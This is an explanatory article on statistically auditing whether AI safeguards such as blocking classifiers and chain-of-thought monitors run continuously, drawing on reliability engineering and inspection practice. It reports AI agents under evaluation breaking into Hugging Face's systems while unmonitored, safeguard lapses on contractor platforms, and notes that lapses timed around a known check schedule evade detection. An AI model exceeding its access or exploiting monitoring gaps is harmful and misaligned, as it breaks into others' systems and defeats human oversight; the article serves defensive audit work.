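# Verifying continuous operation of AI safeguards through sampled audits

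## What it means to claim that a safeguard always operates

An AI safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that a developer uses to prevent harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a monitor that tracks what an AI agent does on a company's computers, and a rule that two employees must approve any access to a model's files. Developers tell governments, customers and the public that some of these measures run all the time. An auditor checking such a claim can examine only some moments, requests and records, and must infer the rest from those. Inspectors of factories, hospitals and company accounts faced the same problem long before AI developers did, and much of what we know about it comes from them.

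### The blocking classifier

A blocking classifier is a model that reads an AI system's inputs and outputs and stops those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one that the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon, but could no longer rule this out.

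The classifier is a language model. To build it, Anthropic sorted possible uses of Claude into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that may be legitimate but are close to the threat. It used this written scheme to generate artificial requests and answers, then trained the classifier on them to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones. The classifier reads the user's request and Claude's answer as they arrive and blocks a narrow range of content, at first only content relevant to biological weapons. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would help a weapon-maker mostly through long projects with many rounds of questions, so Anthropic did not aim to block single well-known facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

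A classifier can keep the same name after changes to what it blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised the written rules for a later model and retrained the classifier on new examples, so that it now blocks many fewer harmless biology questions. "The classifier was on all year" may therefore refer to two or three different filters, and an auditor has to know which one was supposed to be running at any given time.

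A classifier can log the time and verdict for each request it reads. Anthropic also runs slower monitors that review conversations afterwards. These perform better because time and computing cost constrain them less, but they cannot intervene immediately. They work "subject to retention and privacy constraints", so an auditor cannot assume that every past conversation is still available.

Requests reach a model by different routes, which may include a public app, a programming interface for other companies' software, a cloud partner's service, a platform for contractors, and the developer's internal use. Each route can have its own code and settings, so a classifier that runs on one may not run on another.

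### A nurse on duty at all hours

American nursing homes pose the auditor's problem in a form that needs no computing. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, or CMS, is the federal agency that sets conditions for homes taking part in the public health-insurance programmes. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) contains the rule in force since February 2026: a home must provide licensed nurses "on a 24-hour basis" and put one of them in charge on every shift. (The repeal in the title removed a stricter rule of 2024, under which a registered nurse, a more highly trained grade, would have had to be on site day and night. Registered nurses now have to be there for eight consecutive hours a day.)

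Inspectors see very little of those 24 hours. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Survey and Certification of Long-Term Care Facilities* require state agencies to inspect each home without warning within 15 months of its last inspection, and to keep the statewide average interval to 12 months or less. A visit takes a few days. If inspectors come once a year for four days, they are in the building on about 1 percent of days. Even if they find a nurse on duty on all four, they don't know whether one was there on a Sunday night three months earlier, and the home may have brought in extra staff for the visit.

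Daily payroll-based records give some idea of what happens between inspections. The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, reviewed these records for 12,862 nursing homes for 2018 and found that 943 of them, or 7 percent, reported 30 or more days below at least one federal staffing minimum. Another 900 reported 16 to 29 such days. These figures combine shortfalls in registered-nurse hours with shortfalls in round-the-clock cover, and the homes supplied the data themselves, so they are not a count of nights without a nurse. If a home had 30 short-staffed days scattered at random over the year, a four-day inspection would have about a seven in ten chance of missing all of them.

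A state may waive the 24-hour staffing requirement for a home that has tried hard to recruit and failed. Among other conditions, a registered nurse or a physician must respond immediately when the home calls. Under such a waiver, an hour without a licensed nurse is not a breach. Blocking classifiers can have exemptions too. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain actions of its classifier, because legitimate biologists sometimes need what it blocks, and keeps the right to switch the classifier back on for them if it finds misuse. Auditors need the list of exemptions before they can say that a safeguard was off when it should have been on.

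### Existing, well designed, running, working

An auditor may have to confirm any of four things about a safeguard. The first is that it exists, meaning that there is a trained classifier and some code that sends traffic through it. The second is that it is designed well, so that the written rules cover the right content and the classifier reads answers as well as questions. The third is that it is running on a given route at a given hour. The fourth is that it works against the threat, meaning that it stops a determined person whose traffic goes through the classifier.

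A claim that a safeguard always operates is about whether it is always running, which is separate from how well it works. Developers have put a lot of visible effort into showing that their safeguards work. Anthropic, for instance, paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The program first covered new classifiers guarding an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and became permanent with Claude Opus 4. This and other testing turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company says it found remedies. An auditor can use such results to judge how hard the classifier is to beat where it is running, but not whether there are routes on which nobody has connected it.

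A safeguard can pass every test of its strength and still not be running when it is needed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has a monitor that reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the current version of this monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and has revised the monitor since the incident, so readers may want to discount it somewhat. But the monitor was not reading this workload, so even a perfect detection rate would not have helped.

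Whether this counts as the monitor failing in use depends on what OpenAI intended it to cover. OpenAI said it had focused such monitoring on internal coding and much less on research workloads. The case of Anthropic's biology classifiers looks more like a plain failure to run. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not operate on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026.

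People have ordinary reasons for leaving a safeguard off. It interferes with some legitimate work, and evaluators often want to see what a model can do without it. It also uses computing power. SecurityWeek reports OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing that goes into running the models it monitors.

### Three forms of continuous claim

A continuous claim is a statement that a safeguard operated throughout a period on everything its developer intended it to cover. A lapse is a stretch of time or a portion of traffic in which the safeguard did not operate. Continuous claims come in three forms, which differ in the lapses they allow. For a single route over a period of length T, let s(t) equal 1 if the safeguard is operating at time t and 0 if it is not.

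- **"Never off."** s(t) = 1 at every moment of the period. The claim allows no lapse at all.
- **"On for at least 99.9 percent."** The average of s(t) over the period is 0.999 or more. A year has 8,760 hours, so lapses may add up to 8.76 hours. Counted in traffic, the claim allows 1,000 unread requests in every million.
- **"Never off for longer than d."** Each unbroken lapse lasts at most d, say ten minutes. The claim sets no limit on how many such lapses there are.

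Cloud computing contracts commonly use a percentage to state how often a service is available. Using a percentage for a safeguard has a weakness, because it doesn't show how the gaps in coverage are distributed. Suppose a contractor platform carries one in every thousand requests that a model receives. The developer could leave the classifier off on that platform all year and still truthfully claim that it was "on for 99.9 percent of traffic." The percentage of time covered can also differ from the percentage of traffic covered. Eight hours is about a thousandth of a year, but turning the classifier off for eight hours in the busiest week may let through far more than a thousandth of the year's requests.

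The form that sets a maximum outage length has the opposite weakness. A classifier that repeatedly turns off for nine minutes and on for one satisfies "never off for longer than ten minutes" even though it is off 90 percent of the time.

The form an auditor should care about depends on the threat. If Anthropic's experts are right that dangerous help with biology takes a long series of exchanges, an attacker gains little from an isolated one-minute lapse but a great deal from a small route that stays open for months. But an AI agent with access to live systems may do its damage within minutes, in which case even a small d is too large.

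### What would refute each form

A check is one inspection of whether the safeguard is operating, at one moment or on one request. The simplest check on a blocking classifier is to send a request that it is known to stop. If the request is stopped, the check is clean. If the model answers, the auditor has to rule out that the classifier read the request and misjudged it, because that would be a weakness in the classifier rather than a lapse in its operation. A log of every request the classifier reads would show whether it had read this one.

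Once the auditor has ruled out such a misjudgement, one failed check refutes the claim that the safeguard is never off, no matter how many clean checks came before.

No finite number of clean checks at separate moments can prove that a safeguard always operates, because it could lapse and recover between two checks. Suppose an auditor checks a classifier at a thousand moments in a year and finds it on every time. The auditor would get the same results if the classifier had gone off for a few minutes between the 400th check and the 401st. More checks shorten the gaps but don't eliminate them. A claim that the classifier ran on every request could in principle be proved, because the number of requests is finite and someone could verify all of them, but that would no longer be sampling.

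A single failed check does not refute the claim that a safeguard is on at least 99.9 percent of the time, because that claim allows some lapses. An auditor can refute it with a measured total, such as logs that show nine hours of lapses in a year. A random sample can also provide evidence against it, if more checks fail than the claim makes plausible. If a classifier is off 0.1 percent of the time, a thousand checks at random moments will find it off once on average, and only about four in a thousand such audits will find it off five or more times. Five failures would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, but not a disproof.

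To refute "never off for longer than d", an auditor has to show that a single lapse lasted longer than d. Two failed checks an hour apart do not prove this, because the classifier may have come back on in between. This form of claim is easier to confirm than the other two. If checks cover the whole period at intervals of no more than d and all pass, any lapse must have fit between two neighbouring checks and been shorter than d. Each route needs its own checks, and a d of ten minutes requires more than 52,000 a year per route.

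### What developers have actually claimed

Published claims rarely fit these forms so neatly. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) listed "always-on detection systems" among the company's protections and stated that it had deployed its monitors "across all product surfaces with frontier models". When a filter flags a response as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, with a human reviewer if needed. The deployment claim is a statement of fact in the "never off" form, and it covers every route that customers use. One unmonitored request to a frontier model through an OpenAI product would refute it. The unmonitored evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach does not refute it, because that evaluation was internal and the claim covers only products.

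Anthropic's 2025 document describes its classifiers as "consistent across environments", including for models running on partners' systems. This too is a statement of fact about routes, and it does not explicitly cover time. It comes with the exemptions for vetted users, and Anthropic adds that it may turn off all the protections if it concludes that a model does not need them. By August 2026 the wording had become more careful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) limits the claim to "generally released models", whose classifiers "run over Claude's inputs and outputs in real time", and explains that outside evaluators of hacking ability and some early partners get models with reduced safeguards. In the same post, Anthropic reports that its after-the-fact monitoring now reaches "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", that is, its own staff's use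 of AI agents. This resembles a percentage claim with "most" in place of the number, but it counts kinds of use, and a single omitted kind could account for much of the traffic.

In August 2026, OpenAI committed to extending its chain-of-thought monitoring "with the goal of covering all workloads where the model is connected to tools". If an auditor had found an unmonitored workload the next day, that would have shown that OpenAI had not reached its goal, but not that its statement was false. SecurityWeek reports that the monitoring is now mandatory for all tool-using reinforcement-learning training and evaluation of models at or above the capability tier that OpenAI calls Sol, which is firmer than a goal. But a mandatory standard, like the nursing-home minimums in 2018, establishes what staff have to do, not that they always do it.

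OpenAI's report also sets a goal for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. This limits the delay between a detection and the alert, but not how long the monitor can be off, so it isn't a claim of the form "never off for longer than d". A monitor that is off detects nothing, so OpenAI could meet the target every time even if the monitor were down for a week.

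## What a run of clean checks shows

Suppose an auditor checks a blocking classifier at n moments in a year and finds it running every time. The checks cannot exclude a short lapse, but a long lapse, or many short ones, would probably have made at least one check fail. The auditor can therefore calculate how much lapsed time is still plausible after a clean run. To begin with, assume that the auditor checks a single route at random moments and that every check made during a lapse detects it.

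### From clean checks to an upper bound

Let p be the share of the year during which the classifier was off. A check at a random moment finds the classifier on with probability 1 − p, so n independent random checks all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If the classifier was off for 10 percent of the year, or about five weeks, twelve checks would all come back clean with probability 0.9^12, or 28 percent. If it was off for 30 percent of the year, that probability falls to 1.4 percent. Twelve clean checks are therefore strong evidence that the classifier wasn't off for 30 percent of the year, but only weak evidence that it wasn't off for 10 percent.

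Statisticians customarily draw the line at a probability of 5 percent. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the share p at which a clean run would have had exactly a one-in-twenty chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For larger n, p is roughly 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations, and gave it for n above 30. With 12 checks, the rule gives 25 percent, a little more than the exact figure.

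| Clean checks at random moments in a year | Upper bound on the lapsed share | The same bound as time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 81 days |
| 59 | 5% | 18 days |
| 365 | 0.8% | 72 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |

The bound in the last column is about three times the average interval between checks. An auditor who checks once a day on average can rule out more than about three days of lapses in the year, and one who checks monthly can rule out more than about three months.

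An auditor needs 2,995 clean checks, or about one every three hours for a year, to support the claim with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard was on at least 99.9 percent of the time. If one check fails, the requirement rises to about 4,740 checks, because the auditor then has to show that a safeguard off for more than 0.1 percent of the time would rarely produce so few failures. For 99 percent confidence, the auditor needs about half as many clean checks again, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6.

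The 95 percent confidence level means that if auditors used this method on many classifiers, the true lapsed share would exceed the calculated bound in at most one case in twenty. The probability that this particular classifier's lapsed share is below its bound may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. The 81-day bound is the longest total lapse that twelve clean checks cannot rule out at this confidence level, not an estimate of how long the classifier was off.

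### Why the moments should be random

The calculation doesn't depend on how the lapses are arranged. One lapse of 72 hours and 432 lapses of ten minutes cover the same share of the year, so a random check is equally likely to fall during a lapse in either case. Because the auditor picks the moments at random, they don't need a theory of why classifiers fail.

An auditor can choose when to check by using a Poisson process, in which checks come at an average rate λ and the chance of one in the next minute doesn't depend on when the last one was. Paxson (1998) explains how to generate such a schedule in *Framework for IP Performance Metrics*, a set of guidelines for measuring the internet. For each gap, the auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and sets the gap to −ln(U)/λ. At an average of one check a day, a draw of 0.5 gives a gap of 17 hours and a draw of 0.05 gives one of three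 days. It is best to draw up the whole schedule in advance and keep to it, because each check takes time and would otherwise delay the later ones.

Wolff (1982), in *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*, proved the general result behind this practice. When observations follow a Poisson process, the fraction that find a system in a given state approaches the fraction of time the system spends in that state. Over any finite period, the expected number that find it in that state equals the observation rate times the expected time it spends there. If a classifier is off for 73 hours in a year and an auditor checks it once a day on average, about three checks should fail. A particular audit may find no failures or six, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it has no tendency to err in one direction.

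Wolff's proof requires "lack of anticipation", meaning that what the system has done so far must be independent of when future observations will come. The observations may still influence the system, so the result holds even if a failed check prompts engineers to switch the classifier back on.

An auditor can break the requirement without meaning to. Suppose engineers take the classifier down for an update and ask the auditor to come back in an hour. If the auditor agrees, the check that would have failed never takes place. Under the version of the requirement in *On Arrivals That See Time Averages*, a later paper on the same problem, the chance of an observation at any instant must not depend on the system's state at that instant. The auditor should run the check during the update and record the result, then ask whether the developer had blocked requests while the classifier was down.

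Wolff also covered observation rates that vary over time. Periods with more frequent checks then count for more in the average. An auditor who checks twice as often by day as by night has to correct for this when estimating the share of time spent in lapses. But if the checking rate follows the traffic, the average estimates the share of requests that arrived during lapses, which is more useful for many threats.

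Checks at equal intervals are simpler to run. Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues (2006), in *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement*, argue that engineers have overstated the importance of Poisson timing. They simulated a queue of network packets and measured its delays with probes sent on several schedules. When the probes put no load on the queue, all the schedules recovered the true average delay, including an equally spaced one with a random starting point. When the probes added to the load, only the Poisson schedule stayed unbiased. In a further simulation with bursts of other traffic, at least one schedule gave less scattered estimates than the Poisson one. An occasional test request barely affects a classifier, so an auditor concerned only with bias could use either equal or Poisson intervals.

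Equally spaced checks can mislead in nearly every audit, even when the method is unbiased. Suppose a classifier restarts at three o'clock each night and is off for twelve minutes, which is 73 hours a year, or 0.8 percent of the time. An auditor who picks a time of day at random and checks at that time every day has a 0.8 percent chance of picking the restart, in which case all 365 checks fail. Otherwise they all come back clean. The average over many such audits is correct, but more than 99 in 100 would miss the nightly gap. If the auditor instead spreads 365 checks at random over the year, the chance of catching the restart at least once is 95 percent. The formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) therefore does not hold for equally spaced checks. Paxson warns internet engineers about the same problem, which arises when the measurements and the thing measured have the same period, or when one period is a multiple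 of the other.

Poisson schedules, however, sometimes leave long gaps between checks. When checks average one a day, one gap in twenty is longer than three days. A reasonable compromise is to make one check a day at a random moment within that day. Neighbouring checks are then never more than 48 hours apart, and the upper bound still holds. The chance of a clean run is the product of the daily chances of a clean check. For a given total of lapsed time, this product is largest when the lapsed time is spread equally across the days, and it then equals (1 − p)^n. If the lapses fall unevenly, a clean run is less likely, so the bound is conservative.

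### The sampled year and the next one

The bounds in the table hold only if the moments are drawn from the whole year. If an auditor makes 59 random checks in the second week of March and finds the classifier on every time, the 5 percent bound applies only to that week. The classifier could have been off for the other 51 weeks and still passed. Picking the week at random helps little if the classifier tends to stay on or off for weeks at a stretch. All 59 checks will then find it in the same state, so together they give about as much evidence as one random check of the year, and for n = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent. *How nearly do arriving customers see time-average behavior* describes the same effect in queues. When customers arrive in rare, heavy bursts, most of them can find a long queue in a system that is usually empty. Nursing-home inspectors who visit for four consecutive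 days once a year face a similar problem.

Spreading the checks over the year solves this problem for that year but not for the next. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes two kinds of study that statisticians tend to treat alike. An enumerative study estimates how many units of an existing list belong to some class, for instance to settle a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study is meant to guide action on the process that produces the units, to improve what it produces in the future. Tests of wheat varieties, drugs and manufacturing processes are analytic. A statistician can reduce the sampling error in an enumerative study to any level by taking a larger sample. According to the Deming Institute's abstract of the article, Deming held that the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study is impossible to compute.

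An auditor can draw a random sample only from hours that have already passed. A regulator who uses last year's checks to decide whether to trust a developer next year is therefore assuming that whatever causes lapses will keep operating in the same way, which the checks cannot establish.

Even when the causes of lapses stay the same, how well one year's results predict the next year's depends on whether the lapses are clustered. If a classifier drops out for a few seconds thousands of times a year, for unrelated reasons, the total time off will be similar from year to year. But suppose that a faulty software release disconnects the classifier once every five years on average, and that without an auditor nobody notices for three months. Over several decades without audits, the classifier would be off nearly 5 percent of the time. Yet about four years in five pass without a disconnection, and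 an auditor who checked daily in such a year would find nothing and report an upper bound of 0.8 percent. That bound is correct for the audited year, but as a forecast for years without an audit it would be too low by a factor of six.

More checks in the same year would not help here, because even someone who watched the classifier continuously and saw no disconnection would have only one year of evidence. The rule of three applies again, with years in place of checks. At 95 percent confidence, one year without a disconnection rules out only rates above three a year, and ruling out rates above one in five years would take fifteen years without one. Auditors can gather this evidence faster by observing many similar systems at once, provided the systems fail independently.

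### Catching a lapse of a given length

An upper bound on the share of time a safeguard was lapsed is of limited use if the threat depends on how long a single lapse lasts. Auditors then need to know the chance that a check will fall within a lapse of length d.

If checks come every T hours from a random starting point, the first check after a lapse begins is equally likely to come at any time in the next T hours. The auditor therefore catches a lapse of d hours with probability d/T, or 1 if d is longer than T. With Poisson checks at rate λ, the chance of no check during the lapse is e^(−λd), so the auditor catches it with probability 1 − e^(−λd). For a six-hour lapse and an average of one check a day, the probability is 25 percent with regular checks and 22 percent with Poisson checks.

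| Length of the lapse | Caught by a check every 24 hours | Caught by Poisson checks averaging one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 6 hours | 25% | 22% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 63% |
| 72 hours | 100% | 95% |

Equally spaced checks and Poisson checks both rarely catch lapses much shorter than the check interval, and they do about equally well. Equal spacing does better for lapses of about a day or more, because Poisson checks sometimes bunch together and leave a gap elsewhere. This advantage assumes that lapses begin independently of the schedule, but an operator who knows the schedule could time lapses around the checks.

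Several lapses are easier to catch than a single lapse of the same length as each, because under Poisson checks the chance of catching at least one depends only on their total length. Checks averaging one a day have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of twelve separate six-hour lapses, the same as for a single 72-hour lapse. A year of clean checks at that rate is therefore quite good evidence that a classifier did not go down for six hours every month, but poor evidence that it did not go down for six hours once.

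Very long lapses take very few checks to detect. While Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its human-feedback platforms, a single test request there at almost any time could have revealed the lapse. The difficulty was in checking the right place, and no number of checks elsewhere would have revealed the lapse.

### How long silent failures last

Anyone deciding how often to check a safeguard needs to know how much downtime to expect under each schedule. Reliability engineers worked this out for equipment such as the valves that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. These valves stay open for months, and if one jams, nobody notices until a test or an emergency. A classifier that has stopped running can go unnoticed in the same way, because ordinary users still get their answers.

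Let f be the failure rate and T the interval between tests, and suppose that every test finds any failure and that repair is immediate. The chance of a failure in one interval is about f × T. A failure is equally likely to occur early or late in the interval, so on average it lasts for T/2 before the test reveals it. The expected lapsed time per interval is then f × T × T/2, and dividing by T gives the expected share of time failed:

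f × T/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand derive this as an average "probability of failure on demand" (PFD) in their lecture slides, *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*. They explain that it can also be read as the mean fraction of time the equipment is down. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the same formula for partial tests of safety equipment in *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, assuming that repairs are short compared with the test interval.

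If a classifier fails silently once every 500 days on average and is checked every 30 days, the expected share of time it is off is 30/(2 × 500), or 3 percent. With daily checks, it is 0.1 percent. If a monthly check finds the classifier off, the best guess is that it has been off for about 15 days. Investigators should review roughly the last 15 days of traffic, or up to 30 days to be safe.

A classifier that is off 3 percent of the time in this way will still pass most of its monthly checks. On average, it passes about 16 checks in a row between two failures, which takes well over a year. Lundteigen and Rausand give a more extreme case, in which a component fails about once in 57 years and is tested once a year. It passes 56 tests on average before one finds a failure. Long clean runs are normal for equipment that works properly, but they also occur with equipment that is much less reliable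 than its owner would like.

Repairs add f times the average repair time. If engineers need two days to restore the classifier described above, repairs add 0.4 percent, four times what the delay in noticing a failure adds under daily checks. Checking every hour would then help little, and the developer would do better to speed up repairs. Lundteigen and Rausand leave repair time out of the total if the plant stays in a safe state during repairs. A developer can create an equivalent safe state by refusing all requests on a route until its classifier is back.

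A second filter helps less when one fault can disable both. Suppose two filters fail independently, each at a rate f of once in 500 days, and both are tested every T = 30 days. If either filter alone can block a dangerous answer, the expected share of time with neither running is (f × T)²/3, or about 0.1 percent, compared with 3 percent for a single filter. But the two may share a weak point, such as the gateway that passes traffic to both. If one failure in ten disables both at once, shared failures add 0.3 percent, which is then most of the time with neither filter running. Lundteigen and Rausand find the same effect in an example system that needs two of its three components to work. Shared causes make up one-tenth of its failures and about 87 percent of its expected downtime.

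How often to check also depends on what checks and lapses cost. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* covers systems whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects them, and gives an approximate best interval whose cost is typically within one percent of the minimum. For a rougher calculation, suppose checks are T days apart, the safeguard fails f times per day on average, a check costs c, and a day without the safeguard costs k. The daily cost is then c/T for the checks plus k × f × T/2 for the lapses, which is lowest when T equals the square root of 2c/(k × f). With one failure every 500 days, daily checks are best if a lapsed day costs 1,000 times as much as a check, and monthly checks are best only if it costs barely more than a check. An automated test request costs very little, so monthly checks of a safeguard against biological weapons seem hard to justify.

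All these figures depend on f, and a developer with a new classifier may have very little idea what f is. The formula is most useful for comparing schedules, because as long as failures are rare enough for the approximation to hold, halving the interval halves the expected lapsed share, whatever the exact failure rate.

### Checks that miss lapses

A check can come back clean even when the safeguard is off. Developers train many language models to refuse dangerous requests. If an auditor sends such a request while the classifier is down and the model refuses it, a careless auditor will record that the classifier blocked it.

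Suppose each check detects a lapse with probability q, independently of the others. A random check then fails with probability q × p instead of p. The clean run puts the same upper bound on q × p that it previously put on p, so the bound on p is 1/q times as large. If checks detect a lapse only half the time, the bound doubles. A year of daily clean checks then rules out a lapsed share above 1.6 percent, or about six days, and a claim of "99.9 percent of the time" requires 5,990 clean checks.

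Silent failures are also expected to last longer. With daily checks that each miss a lapse half the time, a failure lasts a day and a half on average instead of half a day, so the classifier that fails every 500 days is off 0.3 percent of the time rather than 0.1 percent. The auditor can compensate with more checks. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact method for finding the best schedule when tests take time and can miss failures.

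Running more checks does not help detect a fault that the checks cannot reveal. Suppose the auditor's program tests only whether the classifier's server is responding. If a coding error makes the system ignore the classifier's outputs, the server will still respond and every check will be clean. *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives two interpretations of the statement that a test has "80 percent coverage". It may mean that the test catches any given fault with probability 80 percent, or that it can reveal 80 percent of faults and can never reveal the rest.

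On the second reading, the faults that the test cannot reveal last until a thorough overhaul or an actual emergency brings them to light. Rausand and Lundteigen give them a separate term, so that with coverage C and an overhaul every T′ the expected share of time failed is

C × f × T/2 + (1 − C) × f × T′/2.

With a failure every 500 days, daily checks that cover 80 percent of faults, and a full inspection once a year, the first term is 0.08 percent and the second is about 7 percent. Nearly all the lapsed time comes from the fifth of faults that the daily check misses, so checking every hour would make no noticeable difference. A daily check with higher coverage would reduce the lapsed time, as would more frequent full inspections.

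Engineers accept partial tests because full ones are expensive or risky. Fully testing an emergency valve often means stopping the plant, so between full tests they move the valve through 15 or 20 percent of its travel. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it will close. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls the assumption that tests reveal every hidden failure overly optimistic for many applications. Auditors of AI safeguards should probably also allow for failures that their tests miss. A full test of a blocking classifier follows the whole path that a user's request would take and confirms from the log that the classifier's verdict stopped the answer. Clean results from a partial test put a bound only on the lapses that the test could detect.

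### How prior beliefs change the conclusion

Two auditors who see the same twelve clean checks may reasonably reach different conclusions. Suppose both assume that the operator is either careful, with the classifier off 0.1 percent of the time, or careless, with it off 10 percent of the time. A careful operator would pass all twelve random checks 99 percent of the time and a careless one 28 percent of the time, so a clean run is 3.5 times as likely with a careful operator.

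Under Bayes' rule, the auditors should multiply their initial odds by this ratio. An auditor who began with a 10 percent suspicion that the operator was careless should now put it at 3 percent. A colleague who began at 90 percent, having caught this operator in a long lapse before, should still put it at 72 percent. After 59 clean checks, the ratio has grown to about 470 and the second auditor's figure falls to 2 percent. With enough checks, the starting point matters little for these two possibilities, but it still matters for any possibility under which the checks would have come back clean anyway, such as a fault they cannot reveal.

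Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) treat the unknown share as a continuous quantity in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray images that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the risk. But radiologists know that the old agent causes such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and might be 95 percent sure beforehand that the new one stays below 0.75 percent. Combining this belief with the data from the 167 patients gives a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. An auditor with good records from many comparable classifiers could tighten a bound in the same way, but the developer's assurances alone would not justify doing so.

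Statisticians have several standard formulas for starting with no opinion about the unknown share, but Winkler and colleagues show that these formulas give very different results when the data contain no events. After ten clean trials, the value that the share has a 95 percent chance of staying below can range from almost zero to 24 percent, depending on the formula. An auditor who reports a probability that the classifier was reliable should therefore state the starting belief, and preferably show how the probability changes with a less favourable one.

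Winkler and colleagues also object to using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the unknown share. They became interested in the question when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 percent, while using the rate supported by the evidence and the doctors' prior knowledge put it at 5.3 percent. The bound overstated the false-alarm rate, which made the disorder seem about a third as likely as it was.

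Auditors can make the same error. Suppose investigators find that a model has given out dangerous instructions, and need to know whether the classifier was off or someone got past it with a jailbreak. If they use the upper bound for the lapsed share as their estimate, an outage will look more likely than the evidence warrants, and they may stop looking for a jailbreak that still works.

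## Whether the checks reach all the traffic

The bounds so far apply to one route that the auditor already knows about, but a developer usually has several. Survey statisticians distinguish the population, which is everything a claim is about, from the sampling frame, which is the list they draw the sample from. For a blocking classifier, the population is every request the developer means it to read. The frame may be a log of requests, a list of products, or the hours of the year for one product. A request missing from the frame cannot be selected, so a clean sample provides no evidence about it.

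Suppose the frame contains a share c of all traffic, and a run of clean checks puts an upper bound b on the lapsed share within it. In the worst case the classifier read none of the remaining traffic, so the bound for all traffic is

c × b + (1 − c).

If the frame contains 95 percent of traffic, 2,995 clean checks bring b down to 0.1 percent, but the overall bound is still just over 5 percent. More checks reduce only b. Often the auditor can't calculate 1 − c, the share of traffic outside the frame, because nobody has measured that traffic.

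Sampling frames become incomplete for ordinary reasons. A company launches a product after the auditor has made the list, another team runs a service for contractors, or some traffic is labeled internal or exempt. In the best-documented lapse of an AI safeguard so far, contractors' traffic was mislabeled as internal.

### Eleven months on the human-feedback platforms

Anthropic pays people to converse with its models on human-feedback platforms and rate the answers. Outside vendors recruit and vet these people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the company's biological classifiers had not run on any of the platforms' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges were involved, or about 400,000 exchanges a day and an average of some 2,700 per person over the whole period.

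The cause was a single setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. The contractors' traffic carried this setting, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter's commentary on the document. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of exchanges that the classifier would have flagged, so dangerous exchanges went through unlogged and never reached a reviewer.

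Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the company's label for individuals or small groups with limited resources who want known chemical or biological weapons, the group the classifiers are meant to stop. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

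The press accounts do not explain how Anthropic found the lapse, though knowing would help other auditors. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports only that the discovery came after the company's previous risk report in February. In April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological classifiers running. Neither Clubic nor The Next Web connects the tip to the discovery of the longer lapse.

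### What sampling would have found

Suppose an auditor had sent one test request a day to Anthropic's public app during those eleven months, and the classifier worked there throughout. All of the roughly 335 checks would have passed, giving an upper bound of 0.9 percent on the lapsed share. That bound would have been correct for the app, but the lapsed share on the human-feedback platforms was 100 percent.

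An auditor could instead pick requests at random from all those the models have answered and look up whether the classifier read each one. The chance of finding the lapse this way depends on the platforms' share of Anthropic's traffic, which the accounts do not give. If that share was 0.1 percent, a sample of 2,995 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the platforms. If it was 0.01 percent, the chance would be 26 percent. But if the auditor sampled from a log that left out the platforms, the chance would be zero for a sample of any size.

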